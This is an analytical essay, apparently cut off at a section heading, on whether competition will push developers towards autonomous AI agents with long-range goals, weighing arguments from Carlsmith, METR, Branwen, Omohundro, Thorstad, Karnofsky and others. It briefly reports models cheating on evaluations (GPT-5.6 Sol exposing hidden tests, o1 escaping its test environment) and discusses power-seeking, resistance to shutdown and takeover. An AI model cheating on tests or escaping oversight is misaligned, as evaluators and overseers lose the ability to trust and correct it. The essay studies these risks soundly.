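# Will competition produce autonomous AI systems that pursue distant goals?

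## What the claim says and what it assumes

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards an objective. It may write and run code, send messages, place orders or steer a vehicle. Tool AI only gives information or proposals, which people then act on or reject. Writers on AI risk have long argued about which kind the world will rely on, and about how far ahead agents will look when choosing actions.

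One position is that autonomy and flexibility are extremely useful, so companies and armies will build AI systems that can act alone over long periods once they are able to, unless someone works to prevent it. Its defenders usually point to military robots out of radio contact and to programs that run their own research. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person approving each step. Flexibility is the ability to choose new means when circumstances differ from those the designers foresaw. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a missile on a pre-set course is highly autonomous but has almost no flexibility, while a chatbot that helps someone replan a ruined holiday is very flexible but has almost no autonomy.

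The claim breaks into five steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can act alone over long periods.
2. Autonomy and flexibility are worth having in at least some uses, in the sense that a tool or a closely watched agent would do the job noticeably worse.
3. Competitive pressure makes actors adopt such systems. Competitive pressure is the loss of profit, position or security that an actor expects if rivals adopt something and it does not.
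4. The systems that actors adopt pursue distant goals. A distant goal is an outcome months or years away that a system's choices serve, beyond the task in hand.
5. All this happens unless someone deliberately prevents it, by limiting autonomy or distant goals for safety's sake, beyond what makes the product sell or the weapon work.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) also begins its six-premise argument with feasibility and incentives. The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. As in his argument, each step here assumes that the earlier ones hold, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, granting the earlier ones, should give the whole claim a chance of about a third.

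Most of the disagreement is about steps 2 to 5. Critics who say that tools or specialised services would work as well reject step 2. Others object to step 3. They grant that autonomy is useful but expect buyers to refuse it, because buyers want a person either in the loop, approving each action, or at least on the loop, watching and able to intervene. (This supervision doesn't count as deliberate prevention, since the customer is paying for it.) Some critics of step 4 doubt that planning far ahead is profitable enough for anyone to want it. Others accept that a system can work for weeks but deny that it would thereby acquire a goal beyond the work. The disagreement over step 5 is about whether companies and governments can hold back while their rivals continue. The robots and the research programs matter mainly to steps 2 and 3, because supervision looks most costly there. If the claim fails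 in those cases, it probably fails elsewhere too.

### Working alone, finishing long tasks, caring about distant outcomes

Discussions of step 4 often run these together, and some ordinary examples pull them apart.

A thermostat works for years without supervision, but it has no long task or distant goal. It only compares the present temperature with a setting and switches the boiler on or off.

A chess engine plans ahead when it gives up a rook now for a checkmate a dozen moves later. But its objective covers only the current game, so it would never lose on purpose to make an opponent complacent in the next one. It doesn't need autonomy either. Many players use an engine as tool AI, reading its proposed move and then deciding whether to play it.

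A coding agent might spend a week rewriting a company's billing system, with nobody checking until the end, and still aim only to produce a system that passes its tests. Evidence of a distant goal would be a choice that makes sense only if the agent is pursuing some later outcome, such as writing code so obscure that the company would have to keep the same agent to maintain it next year.

A chief executive clearly has distant goals. She may open a factory that will lose money for four years. Yet a board supervises her, auditors check her accounts, and she spends much of her day on matters that take less than an hour. An argument for step 4 has to explain why AI systems would become like the chief executive rather than remain like the coding agent, and evidence that their tasks are getting longer isn't enough to explain that.

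### The discount factor

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a standard way of stating how far ahead an objective reaches. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the value of a course of action is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon: 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. It is a soft edge. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%.

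Small differences in the discount factor γ can reverse an agent's choice. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 5 in 200 steps. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 0.67 now, so the agent does better to take the 1. With γ = 0.999, it is worth about 4.1, so the agent does better to wait.

A step can last any length of time, though, so a large γ doesn't by itself amount to a distant goal. A thousand steps take about 17 minutes for a robot that acts once a second, and nearly three years for a program that makes one decision a day. Designers who train in episodes with a fixed end often leave γ at 1 and let the end of the episode limit how far ahead rewards count. Myopic training, at the other extreme, rewards each step by its near results, so the system gains no reward by influencing later steps. In all these cases γ describes what training rewards, and whether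 the trained system's own goals reach equally far is a separate, empirical question.

### How long a task can AI systems complete?

Step 1 is the easiest of the five to measure. The measure most people cite is the task horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A system's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

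METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it defines the length as the geometric mean of their successful times, and it uses estimates where it has no reliable human times. It then runs a model six times on each of the same tasks, which number over a hundred, using software that gives the model tools and lets it act repeatedly. After checking the runs for cheating, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

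The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. People often take it for the length of time an agent can act alone, but METR explicitly rejects that reading. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Difficulty depends on more than length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

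The 50% horizon has grown fast. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By early 2026 it was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Both Claude figures come from a forum post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Only a month earlier, the same author had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026.

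Twelve hours is close to the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly solves and longer ones that it mostly fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model solves nearly everything in the suite, its measured horizon depends on a handful of the longest tasks and on estimates of how long those tasks would take a person.

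Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one task the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that set out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

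METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presented new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but judgment lags behind. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

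The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people were given METR's harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

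Naam makes a harsher criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing the benchmark with figures that companies have released about their own research work. He finds that models reach 80% success in that work only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. He estimates that the benchmark implies task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. These multiples are less reliable than they sound, because he extrapolates the benchmark estimates from a general capability score. But even the four-hour 80% horizon that he reads off METR's own chart for Claude Mythos Preview is 15 times the OpenAI figure.

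The company's numbers show the same gap, but also rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI tested six models on the institute's own work. The six included the two that lead the institute's capability index, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

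The case for step 1 is therefore strong for well-specified software work, where systems already succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person roughly a day and a half. It is much weaker for messy work, and weaker still where failure would do serious harm. A 50% success rate is useless for a weapon, and METR doesn't report the length of task that systems can complete 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks. The evidence against step 1 is mostly a reason to expect it later, since success on real work is rising too.

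### Why distant goals worry people

Many distant goals share the same means. Whatever a system is trying to bring about in five years' time, money, computing power, influence and still being switched on would probably help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A goal that ends with the task gives a system much less reason to gather resources, because gathering takes effort now and helps only later. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ can either receive a reward of 1 per step for ever, or spend 50 steps gathering resources for no reward and then receive 2 per step for ever. The first plan is worth 1/(1−γ) and the second 2γ⁵⁰/(1−γ), so gathering is better when γ⁵⁰ is more than a half, which means γ above about 0.986. With γ = 0.98 the first plan is better, and with γ = 0.99 gathering is worth about 21% more. A system that someone switches off at step 40 never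 collects the later rewards, so a far-sighted system has more to lose from being shut down.

Several theorists have tried to turn this into a general proof. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open, and shutting an agent down removes its options. In an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, the universe is divided into regions, and a superintelligent agent would drain resources from any region it is indifferent to. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that neither result justifies the fear it is meant to support.

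Thorstad's main complaint is that the theorems establish the wrong conclusion. Predictions of catastrophe depend on many agents pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the theorems show at most that power is useful for many goals or that many agents would pursue it, and often they show this only for keeping options open. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

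He also objects that the models assume almost nothing about the people who design the systems, when the interesting question is what happens if designers use some judgment. He thinks some of the dangers have simple technical fixes. He adds that the agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against it, or too amoral to care about them.

Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), also challenges the informal argument. He grants that training can instil unintended goals but sees no reason to expect errors on the scale that catastrophe requires, since language models understand moral reasons well and are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. To illustrate, he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up the research. It refused and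 gave sensible reasons. This is thin evidence, because a model's answer to a question may differ from its conduct during a task, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol taking hidden answers that the test's rules prohibited. Still, Thorstad is surely right that it takes a further argument to get from cheating on a test to the disempowerment of humanity.

The formal half of Thorstad's case seems correct, since a theorem about keeping options open doesn't predict a takeover. But the five steps are about which systems companies and armies will build, so someone could accept everything he says about power and still expect agents with distant goals to spread.

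## The case that usefulness and rivalry lead to autonomous agents

People who expect agents to spread usually start from the fact that waiting for a person takes time. In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that most systems of the day followed a program and left any new kind of action to a human, so they could take new actions only as fast as a person could think. He expected this to become a serious handicap wherever rivals compete on speed, as in high-frequency trading, last-second auction bidding and, above all, war, where one of his examples was missile defence.

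### What a person in the loop costs

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made the same point more exactly. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Branwen, 2016) appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. Suppose a person accounts for a share h of the total time, and the machines that do the rest become s times faster. A job that took 1 unit of time now takes h + (1−h)/s, so the gain in speed is

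1 / (h + (1−h)/s)

If the person takes a tenth of the time (h = 0.1), machines that are ten times faster make the process 5.3 times faster, and machines that are a hundred times faster make it 9.2 times faster. The speedup can never exceed tenfold, because the person still takes the same amount of time. In Branwen's own example, human oversight causes half the delay in a trading program, so faster machines can at most double the program's speed while the overseer stays.

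The reward for removing the person therefore grows as the machines improve. Without the human step the job takes only (1−h)/s, which is faster by a further factor of 1 + hs/(1−h). With h = 0.1 the figures are:

| Speed-up of the machines | Overall gain with the person | Overall gain without the person | Extra factor from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 11 | 2.1 |
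| 100 | 9.2 | 111 | 12 |

A firm that would hardly bother today to remove a human step that takes 10% of its time may be desperate to remove it later, even though the person is no slower than before. Branwen adds that the firm might then accept an AI that is worse than the person in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

This is a strong argument against having someone approve every action in fast work, but a much weaker one against supervision in general, because the firm can choose h. Suppose a supervisor spends six minutes approving each 54 minutes of machine work, which makes h = 0.1 and the ceiling 10. If she instead spends six minutes reviewing ten such stretches together, h falls to about 0.011 and the ceiling rises to 91. A person on the loop adds almost no delay until she intervenes. Removing the supervisor also does little to speed up a project if most of its time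 goes on clinical trials or deliveries.

Branwen also thinks people eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human partners mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, he says, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

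A human checker reduces the number of errors only if she removes more than she adds. If the AI errs in a share e of cases, and she catches a share c of the errors but spoils a share f of the good answers, this requires ec > (1−e)f. Suppose she catches half the errors and spoils one good answer in a hundred. If the AI errs 10% of the time, she removes 5 errors per hundred cases and adds about 0.9. If it errs 1% of the time, she removes 0.5 and adds about 1, so she increases the total. But this treats all errors as equal, and a checker who mostly introduces trivial mistakes may still be worth keeping if she prevents a fatal one.

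### Cheap copies and hungry competitors

A program that needs no supervision is also cheap to copy. Omohundro imagines agents that run small web businesses, such as renting out storage space. They would take payment in bitcoin and hire people online for the few jobs they can't do themselves. A designer who has one profitable agent can run a thousand copies of it.

Suppose each copy of an AI system earns $50 a day and uses $10 of computing. A thousand unsupervised copies make a profit of $40,000 a day. If each copy also needs an hour of attention a day from someone paid $40 an hour, the profit is zero. Then rivals adopt the idea, and earnings fall to $20 a day per copy. Each unsupervised copy still makes a $10 profit, while each supervised copy loses $30 and is shut down. This is the "business arms race" that Omohundro expected, and it takes only a few owners willing to run their systems unsupervised.

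He expected very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so", which was too early for general-purpose agents. Twelve years later, METR put the 50% task horizon of OpenAI's o3 at under two hours. But the incentives he described don't depend on when such systems become possible.

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) applies the argument to whole companies. Businesses have always automated what they could, to save money or because machines did the work better. A sufficiently good AI running a firm would think faster than human managers, take in more information and have no office politics. A firm that kept its human managers would risk losing to a competitor run by such an AI. Sotala expects the pressure to automate to begin while AI systems are still narrow and to grow as they become more general.

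Sotala thinks the risk of being ruined by a malfunctioning AI will restrain established companies more than start-ups, which have to take risks to displace them. Bankruptcy law strengthens his point. Suppose AI control would add $1 million a year to a firm's profits but carries a 1% yearly chance of doing $1 billion of damage. A company with more than $1 billion to lose faces an expected loss of $10 million a year and should refuse. A start-up with $10 million can lose only that much, because its creditors and victims bear the rest. Its expected loss is therefore $100,000 a year, and it should accept.

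Sotala cites algorithmic trading as evidence that firms will take such risks, in particular the $440 million that Knight Capital lost in 2012 through a software fault. The SEC, the US securities regulator, put the loss at more than $460 million. Knight had left an unused function in its order-routing program. In late July it installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the old function, after which the router no longer registered when an order had been filled. In 45 minutes it sent out more than 4 million orders while attempting to fill 212. When Knight stopped it, according to the SEC's order, the firm held a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

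Branwen finds the disaster unsurprising, since no high-frequency trading firm could keep many people in its loops and stay profitable. But Knight didn't need a person to approve each trade. Before the market opened, its system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. As WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains, staff generally didn't read these emails when they arrived, because nobody had designed them as alerts. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, adds that Knight hadn't linked its risk monitor to order entry, so orders didn't stop when the firm passed its own capital limits. They kept going out while technicians looked for the fault. An automatic cut-off would have slowed Knight's trading very little.

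So Knight is good evidence that an established firm, and not just a start-up, will give software the power to lose a fortune before anyone reacts. But it is poor evidence about agents, because the router had a lot of autonomy and almost no flexibility, and it failed by repeating one simple action.

Firms can also hand over control without deciding to. Sotala notes that people who formally approve an AI's advice may lack the time or confidence to question it, especially once it has a good record. Following the advice also protects them from blame. At that point the AI is making the decisions, and replacing the person who approves them is a small step.

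### Can an agent always do what a tool does?

Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves like a tool. Where acting doesn't help, it therefore does as well as the tool, and where acting helps, it can do better. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, and A is the larger set open to an agent, then

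best result in A ≥ best result in T

The inequality holds for the best strategy in each set, but training may not find that strategy. Branwen therefore adds that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help, and "a distant enough horizon to pay for the exploration" where it does.

The second condition requires little foresight, so it need not lead to distant goals. Suppose that advising a customer earns 10 per task, while acting on the customer's behalf earns either 12 or nothing, with equal chances, and a single trial reveals which. The trial earns 6 on average, 4 less than advising. After that, the agent gains an average of 1 per task, because half the time it has found a method that earns 2 more. The trial is worthwhile if there are more than five tasks in all. If the tasks continue indefinitely and the agent discounts future earnings by a factor γ per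 task, γ/(1−γ) must exceed 4, so γ must exceed 0.8. The agent needs even less foresight if its maker runs the trial before selling the system.

The first condition is harder to meet when failures are rare and severe. If acting alone causes a disaster once in 10,000 cases, there is about a 90% chance that a thousand trials will include no disaster. Then the agent will look better than the tool, and its training will not have discouraged it from acting alone.

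Even if both conditions hold, "at least as good" is a modest conclusion. It would be true even if everyone bought systems that could act and used them only for advice. To show that agents will displace tools, Branwen would have to show that acting helps often enough to justify its risks.

He thinks it plainly does, because advice is only a substitute for what people want. People who ask for driving directions want to arrive, preferably without driving, and investors who ask for stock tips want money. He grants that regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters and fear of many systems failing at once "may slow or stop" adoption, but says the pressure for it will always be there. This is a fair account of demand, but a customer may want the outcome and still want to approve the purchase.

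### Is learning a kind of acting?

In the more original half of his essay, Branwen argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its examples, run experiments and decide how long to think about each problem learns more from the same effort than a tool limited to a fixed set of examples.

The simplest case is finding a cut-off point on a line from 0 to 1, when each query reveals only whether a given point lies above or below it. If the points are chosen at random, getting within ε of the cut-off takes on the order of 1/ε queries. A learner that always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval halves that interval each time, so it needs about log₂(1/ε) queries. For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that is about 10 queries instead of roughly a thousand.

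Branwen finds the same advantage at several levels. Networks do better when they can concentrate on the relevant parts of an input, or spend more computation on hard questions. Training goes faster when an algorithm picks the examples and adjusts the size of each learning step. On some problems, a passive learner makes almost no progress. For example, a robot arm that moves at random may never grip anything, so a record of its movements would contain no successes to learn from.

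Two of Branwen's examples are AlphaGo and YouTube. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and reached professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that were absent from the human games. YouTube's earlier recommender predicted the next video. YouTube replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning, which takes account of how a recommendation affects what users do later. The project's lead author said in a 2019 talk that this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Of all Branwen's examples, the YouTube one comes closest to showing that looking further ahead makes money.

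Most of the others don't show that companies will release autonomous agents. Branwen uses "action" so broadly that it includes a network selecting which part of a photograph to examine. The five steps concern agents that do things like place orders or change a company's files. A developer can let a system choose its own training examples, play itself a million times and search over designs in the laboratory, then sell the result as a tool. The argument applies to deployment only where the system must keep learning from the world, as a program that runs its own experiments would.

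Evidence from language models also complicates Branwen's case. GPT-3 learned by predicting a fixed body of text, the kind of training he expects to fall behind. Yet he added a note to the essay saying how well it could imitate agents. That ability counts against his claim that learners must act to become capable. It also weakens the hope that purely predictive training would keep agency out.

### From autonomous systems to rational ones

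A system that acts alone needs a standard for choosing between actions. In a companion post, *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), Omohundro argues that designers who care about results will make that standard as consistent as they can. A missile-defence system, for instance, must weigh the harm an incoming rocket may do against the $100,000 cost of intercepting it. Economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The rational action is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

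An agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes contradict itself. If it would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, it can pay three times and end up with A again. Designers have good reason to avoid such inconsistency when lives are at stake.

In Omohundro's formal version, the agent receives a sensation and takes an action at each of N steps. Its utility depends on the whole sequence of sensations, and at each step it picks the action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will also act rationally later. The exact calculation is impractical because it takes on the order of N·Sᴺ·Aᴺ operations, where S is the number of possible sensations and A the number of possible actions. With ten of each and ten steps, that is 10²¹ operations, so real systems must approximate. Omohundro expects the best approximation to change as computers improve, from fixed reactions to learning,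 then deliberation, then self-improvement. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, the paper behind both posts, concludes that rational systems have drives towards self-protection, replication, efficiency and acquiring resources.

The weak point in Omohundro's argument is N, the time horizon. Designers want consistency, but a system can be consistent even if N covers only the next few minutes. A missile-defence system could maximise expected utility perfectly over a single attack and be indifferent to the next one. If it also had to ration interceptors over a long war, its designers would have a reason to extend N, but that reason would come from the job and not from rationality itself. Omohundro's argument makes it likely that autonomous systems will pursue their objectives coherently, but it doesn't establish how far ahead those objectives will reach.

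### How confident should we be that planning is useful?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* reaches a similar conclusion more hesitantly. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strong incentives to build APS systems.

He puts most weight on usefulness. Selling a product, running a research programme and winning a campaign all seem to require predicting the results of one's actions and choosing accordingly, as well as understanding other people and the available sources of power. He would be substantially reassured if APS systems turned out to have no special advantage in such work.

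Carlsmith's second reason is that available techniques may favour such systems even for tasks that don't need them. It may be cheaper to train one general planner with a broad understanding of the world and adapt it to many jobs than to build a separate system for each. Today's language models partly fit this description, since companies train them on huge amounts of text and then adapt them to tasks such as coding and customer service. Training on so much text also makes it hard to keep a system from learning about its own situation.

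Carlsmith's third reason is that planning may appear as a by-product of sophistication, whether or not anybody wants it. A system trained hard enough to predict text might develop internal planning because planning helps it predict. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It also notes that companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. That supports Carlsmith's first reason but makes the third harder to assess, because when developers deliberately train for initiative, an example of initiative can't show how much would have appeared by accident.

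All three count as incentives in Carlsmith's sense. If people will pay for tables and flammable wood makes the cheapest ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. He gives an 80% chance that strong incentives will exist if APS systems become feasible. He puts feasibility by 2070 at 65%, so his probability for both is 52%.

He leaves the other 20% mainly because he distrusts his own intuition. He thinks the argument that an AI will need some ability for a task because humans use it has often been wrong. In 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars managed without much understanding of what was going on around them. The evidence since then is mixed, at least for code. Short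 programs turned out to need no obvious planning, but long debugging tasks like METR's are hard to finish without any.

Carlsmith also doubts that one system has to do all the planning. In his example, a company automates its chief executive's strategic work with four systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would judge them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plans into tasks. None of the four is trying to maximise the company's earnings, but together they plan strategically towards that end. A person could do one of these jobs as a check, although Carlsmith expects pressure to automate that job too as the other systems get faster.

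So his 80% estimate includes cases where a collection of modest components does the planning, and his definition of agentic planning doesn't require long-term objectives. Someone could agree with him entirely about incentives and still doubt step 4.

### Tool World and Agent World

Unlike these writers, Sytsma (2025) tried to measure what autonomy would be worth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the research organisation RAND, simulates two extreme versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In Agent World, AI systems can replace both, and they begin to multiply themselves in some year between 2026 and 2030.

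The two economies differ in a single term of the production function. In Tool World, output is

Y = Kᵅ(A·L)¹⁻ᵅ

where K is physical capital, A the level of technology, L the number of human workers and α = 0.35. In Agent World, L becomes L + ωL_AI, where L_AI is the number of AI workers and ω is how many people each one replaces. If the AI workers match the whole human workforce, labour doubles and output rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57%, before any effect on technology. Investment in computing then pays for more AI workers, and AI researchers add to A. In Tool World, AI only makes human researchers 10% to 90% more productive, so growth remains tied to the number of people.

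Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6), and by 2045 its economy was on average about 3.6 times as large. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by a small margin, when agents were inefficient and computing was scarce. The results depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing could support, and next on the share of income that society invested in computing.

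The 3.6 overstates the gap in a typical run. Growth averaged 5.8% in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, and twenty years at those rates would make Agent World's economy only about 2.1 times as large as Tool World's. The median rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, give about 1.7 times. A small number of runs with explosive growth pull the average up.

Sytsma explicitly assumes that somebody has solved the problem of making agents safe, that AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or political trouble. He counts each AI worker as equal to one to ten people, a range he calls highly speculative. He also calls the direction of the result unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by its population.

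That last admission limits how far the model can support step 2. Sytsma compares agents at least as good as people with tools that modestly help researchers. He doesn't compare an agent with an equally capable system whose proposals a person must approve, which would show how much autonomy itself adds. The model also has no rival firms or countries, so it can't show that competition would force anyone to use autonomous agents. It does give a rough estimate of the gain if AI workers become as good as human ones.

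Sytsma also calculates that Tool World would have to offer other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the growth lost by 2045, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He considers 1.2, the figure for a very cautious society, a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe. But a company deciding whether to release an agent would receive only a small part of the safety benefit from holding it back, and could keep much more of the profit from releasing it.

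## The case that tools and specialised services will do instead

Critics of the case for agents think a system that never acted on its own would often be worth nearly as much as an equally capable agent. Sytsma didn't make this comparison. Some critics expect people to use AI mainly for advice. Others expect many narrow systems to divide the work that a general agent would do.

### Calculating without acting

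Holden Karnofsky made the case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then helping to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why he wouldn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent.

His counterexample was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in this process would lead the program to trick her into taking it.

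Karnofsky describes an agent as a program with two instructions:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D.
2. Carry out A.

A tool has the same first instruction, but its second is to report action A, along with its likely consequences and any other actions that score well. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two instructions in nearly all existing software, and so could choose the reporting version. IBM's Watson answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its leading answers with their scores. He thought people should expect much more intelligent software to work the same way.

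The first instruction is ambiguous, though. A reader of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, asked whether the program should predict what happens if people carry out A or what happens if it outputs A. Suppose plan X would save a company $100,000 but has only a 30% chance of persuading the managers, while plan Y would save $60,000 and has a 90% chance. A program that predicts what happens if the managers carry out each plan recommends X. A program that predicts what happens if it outputs each plan calculates an expected saving of $30,000 for X and $54,000 for Y, so it recommends Y. It would also give a high score to persuasive wording, honest or not. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, draws much the same distinction and warns that competition may favour systems with perversely appealing messages anyway.

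Karnofsky also considers the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replies that it can treat its data as fixed and report what else would be worth collecting. Over time, people could let it collect more by itself, skipping their review of steps that had proved reliable. But even if each skipped review is sensible, enough of them turn the tool into an agent that acts without anyone's approval.

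Some people had told Karnofsky that rivals would race to build agents to gain power. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the right response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. Those measures would be deliberate prevention in the sense of step 5. Karnofsky was arguing about what the Singularity Institute should work on, so he didn't need to show that tools would beat agents in the market.

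### A tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that even a pure tool may lead its users to create an agent. Users might ask the tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. The plan might also be less direct, such as copying the AI's software into an agent, or arranging for people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

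Despite the title, the argument works even if the tool doesn't want anything. Suppose a delivery firm asks for the cheapest way to run its vans. Human dispatchers who follow the tool's advice cost $50,000 a month, and letting the tool send orders straight to the drivers costs $5,000. A tool that counts only these costs will recommend replacing the dispatchers. If the firm also counts $60,000 a month in expected losses from unsupervised mistakes, the tool will recommend keeping them. So its advice depends on the same balance of savings and risks that decides step 2.

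One reader objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not propose an agent with a permanent goal of making paperclips, because that agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that an order to stop ends only the tool's own calculation, and the plan it suggested may still create an agent. Both points seem right. The request could well produce an agent, but a good plan would give that agent a goal that ends at a million paperclips. Armstrong's argument leads to a distant goal only if somebody asks for a distant outcome.

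Another reader pointed out that we have plenty of experience with compilers and digital watches, and they don't turn into agents. Google Maps can't propose becoming an agent because it can only suggest routes, but language models can describe almost any plan, including plans that use language models. If someone asks a chatbot how to keep a price list up to date, it may well offer to write a program that updates the list every night. A defender of Armstrong's argument said the real question was how far a toy example generalises. It generalises easily to chatbots, though the user still has to accept the chatbot's offer.

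### Services with a budget and an end

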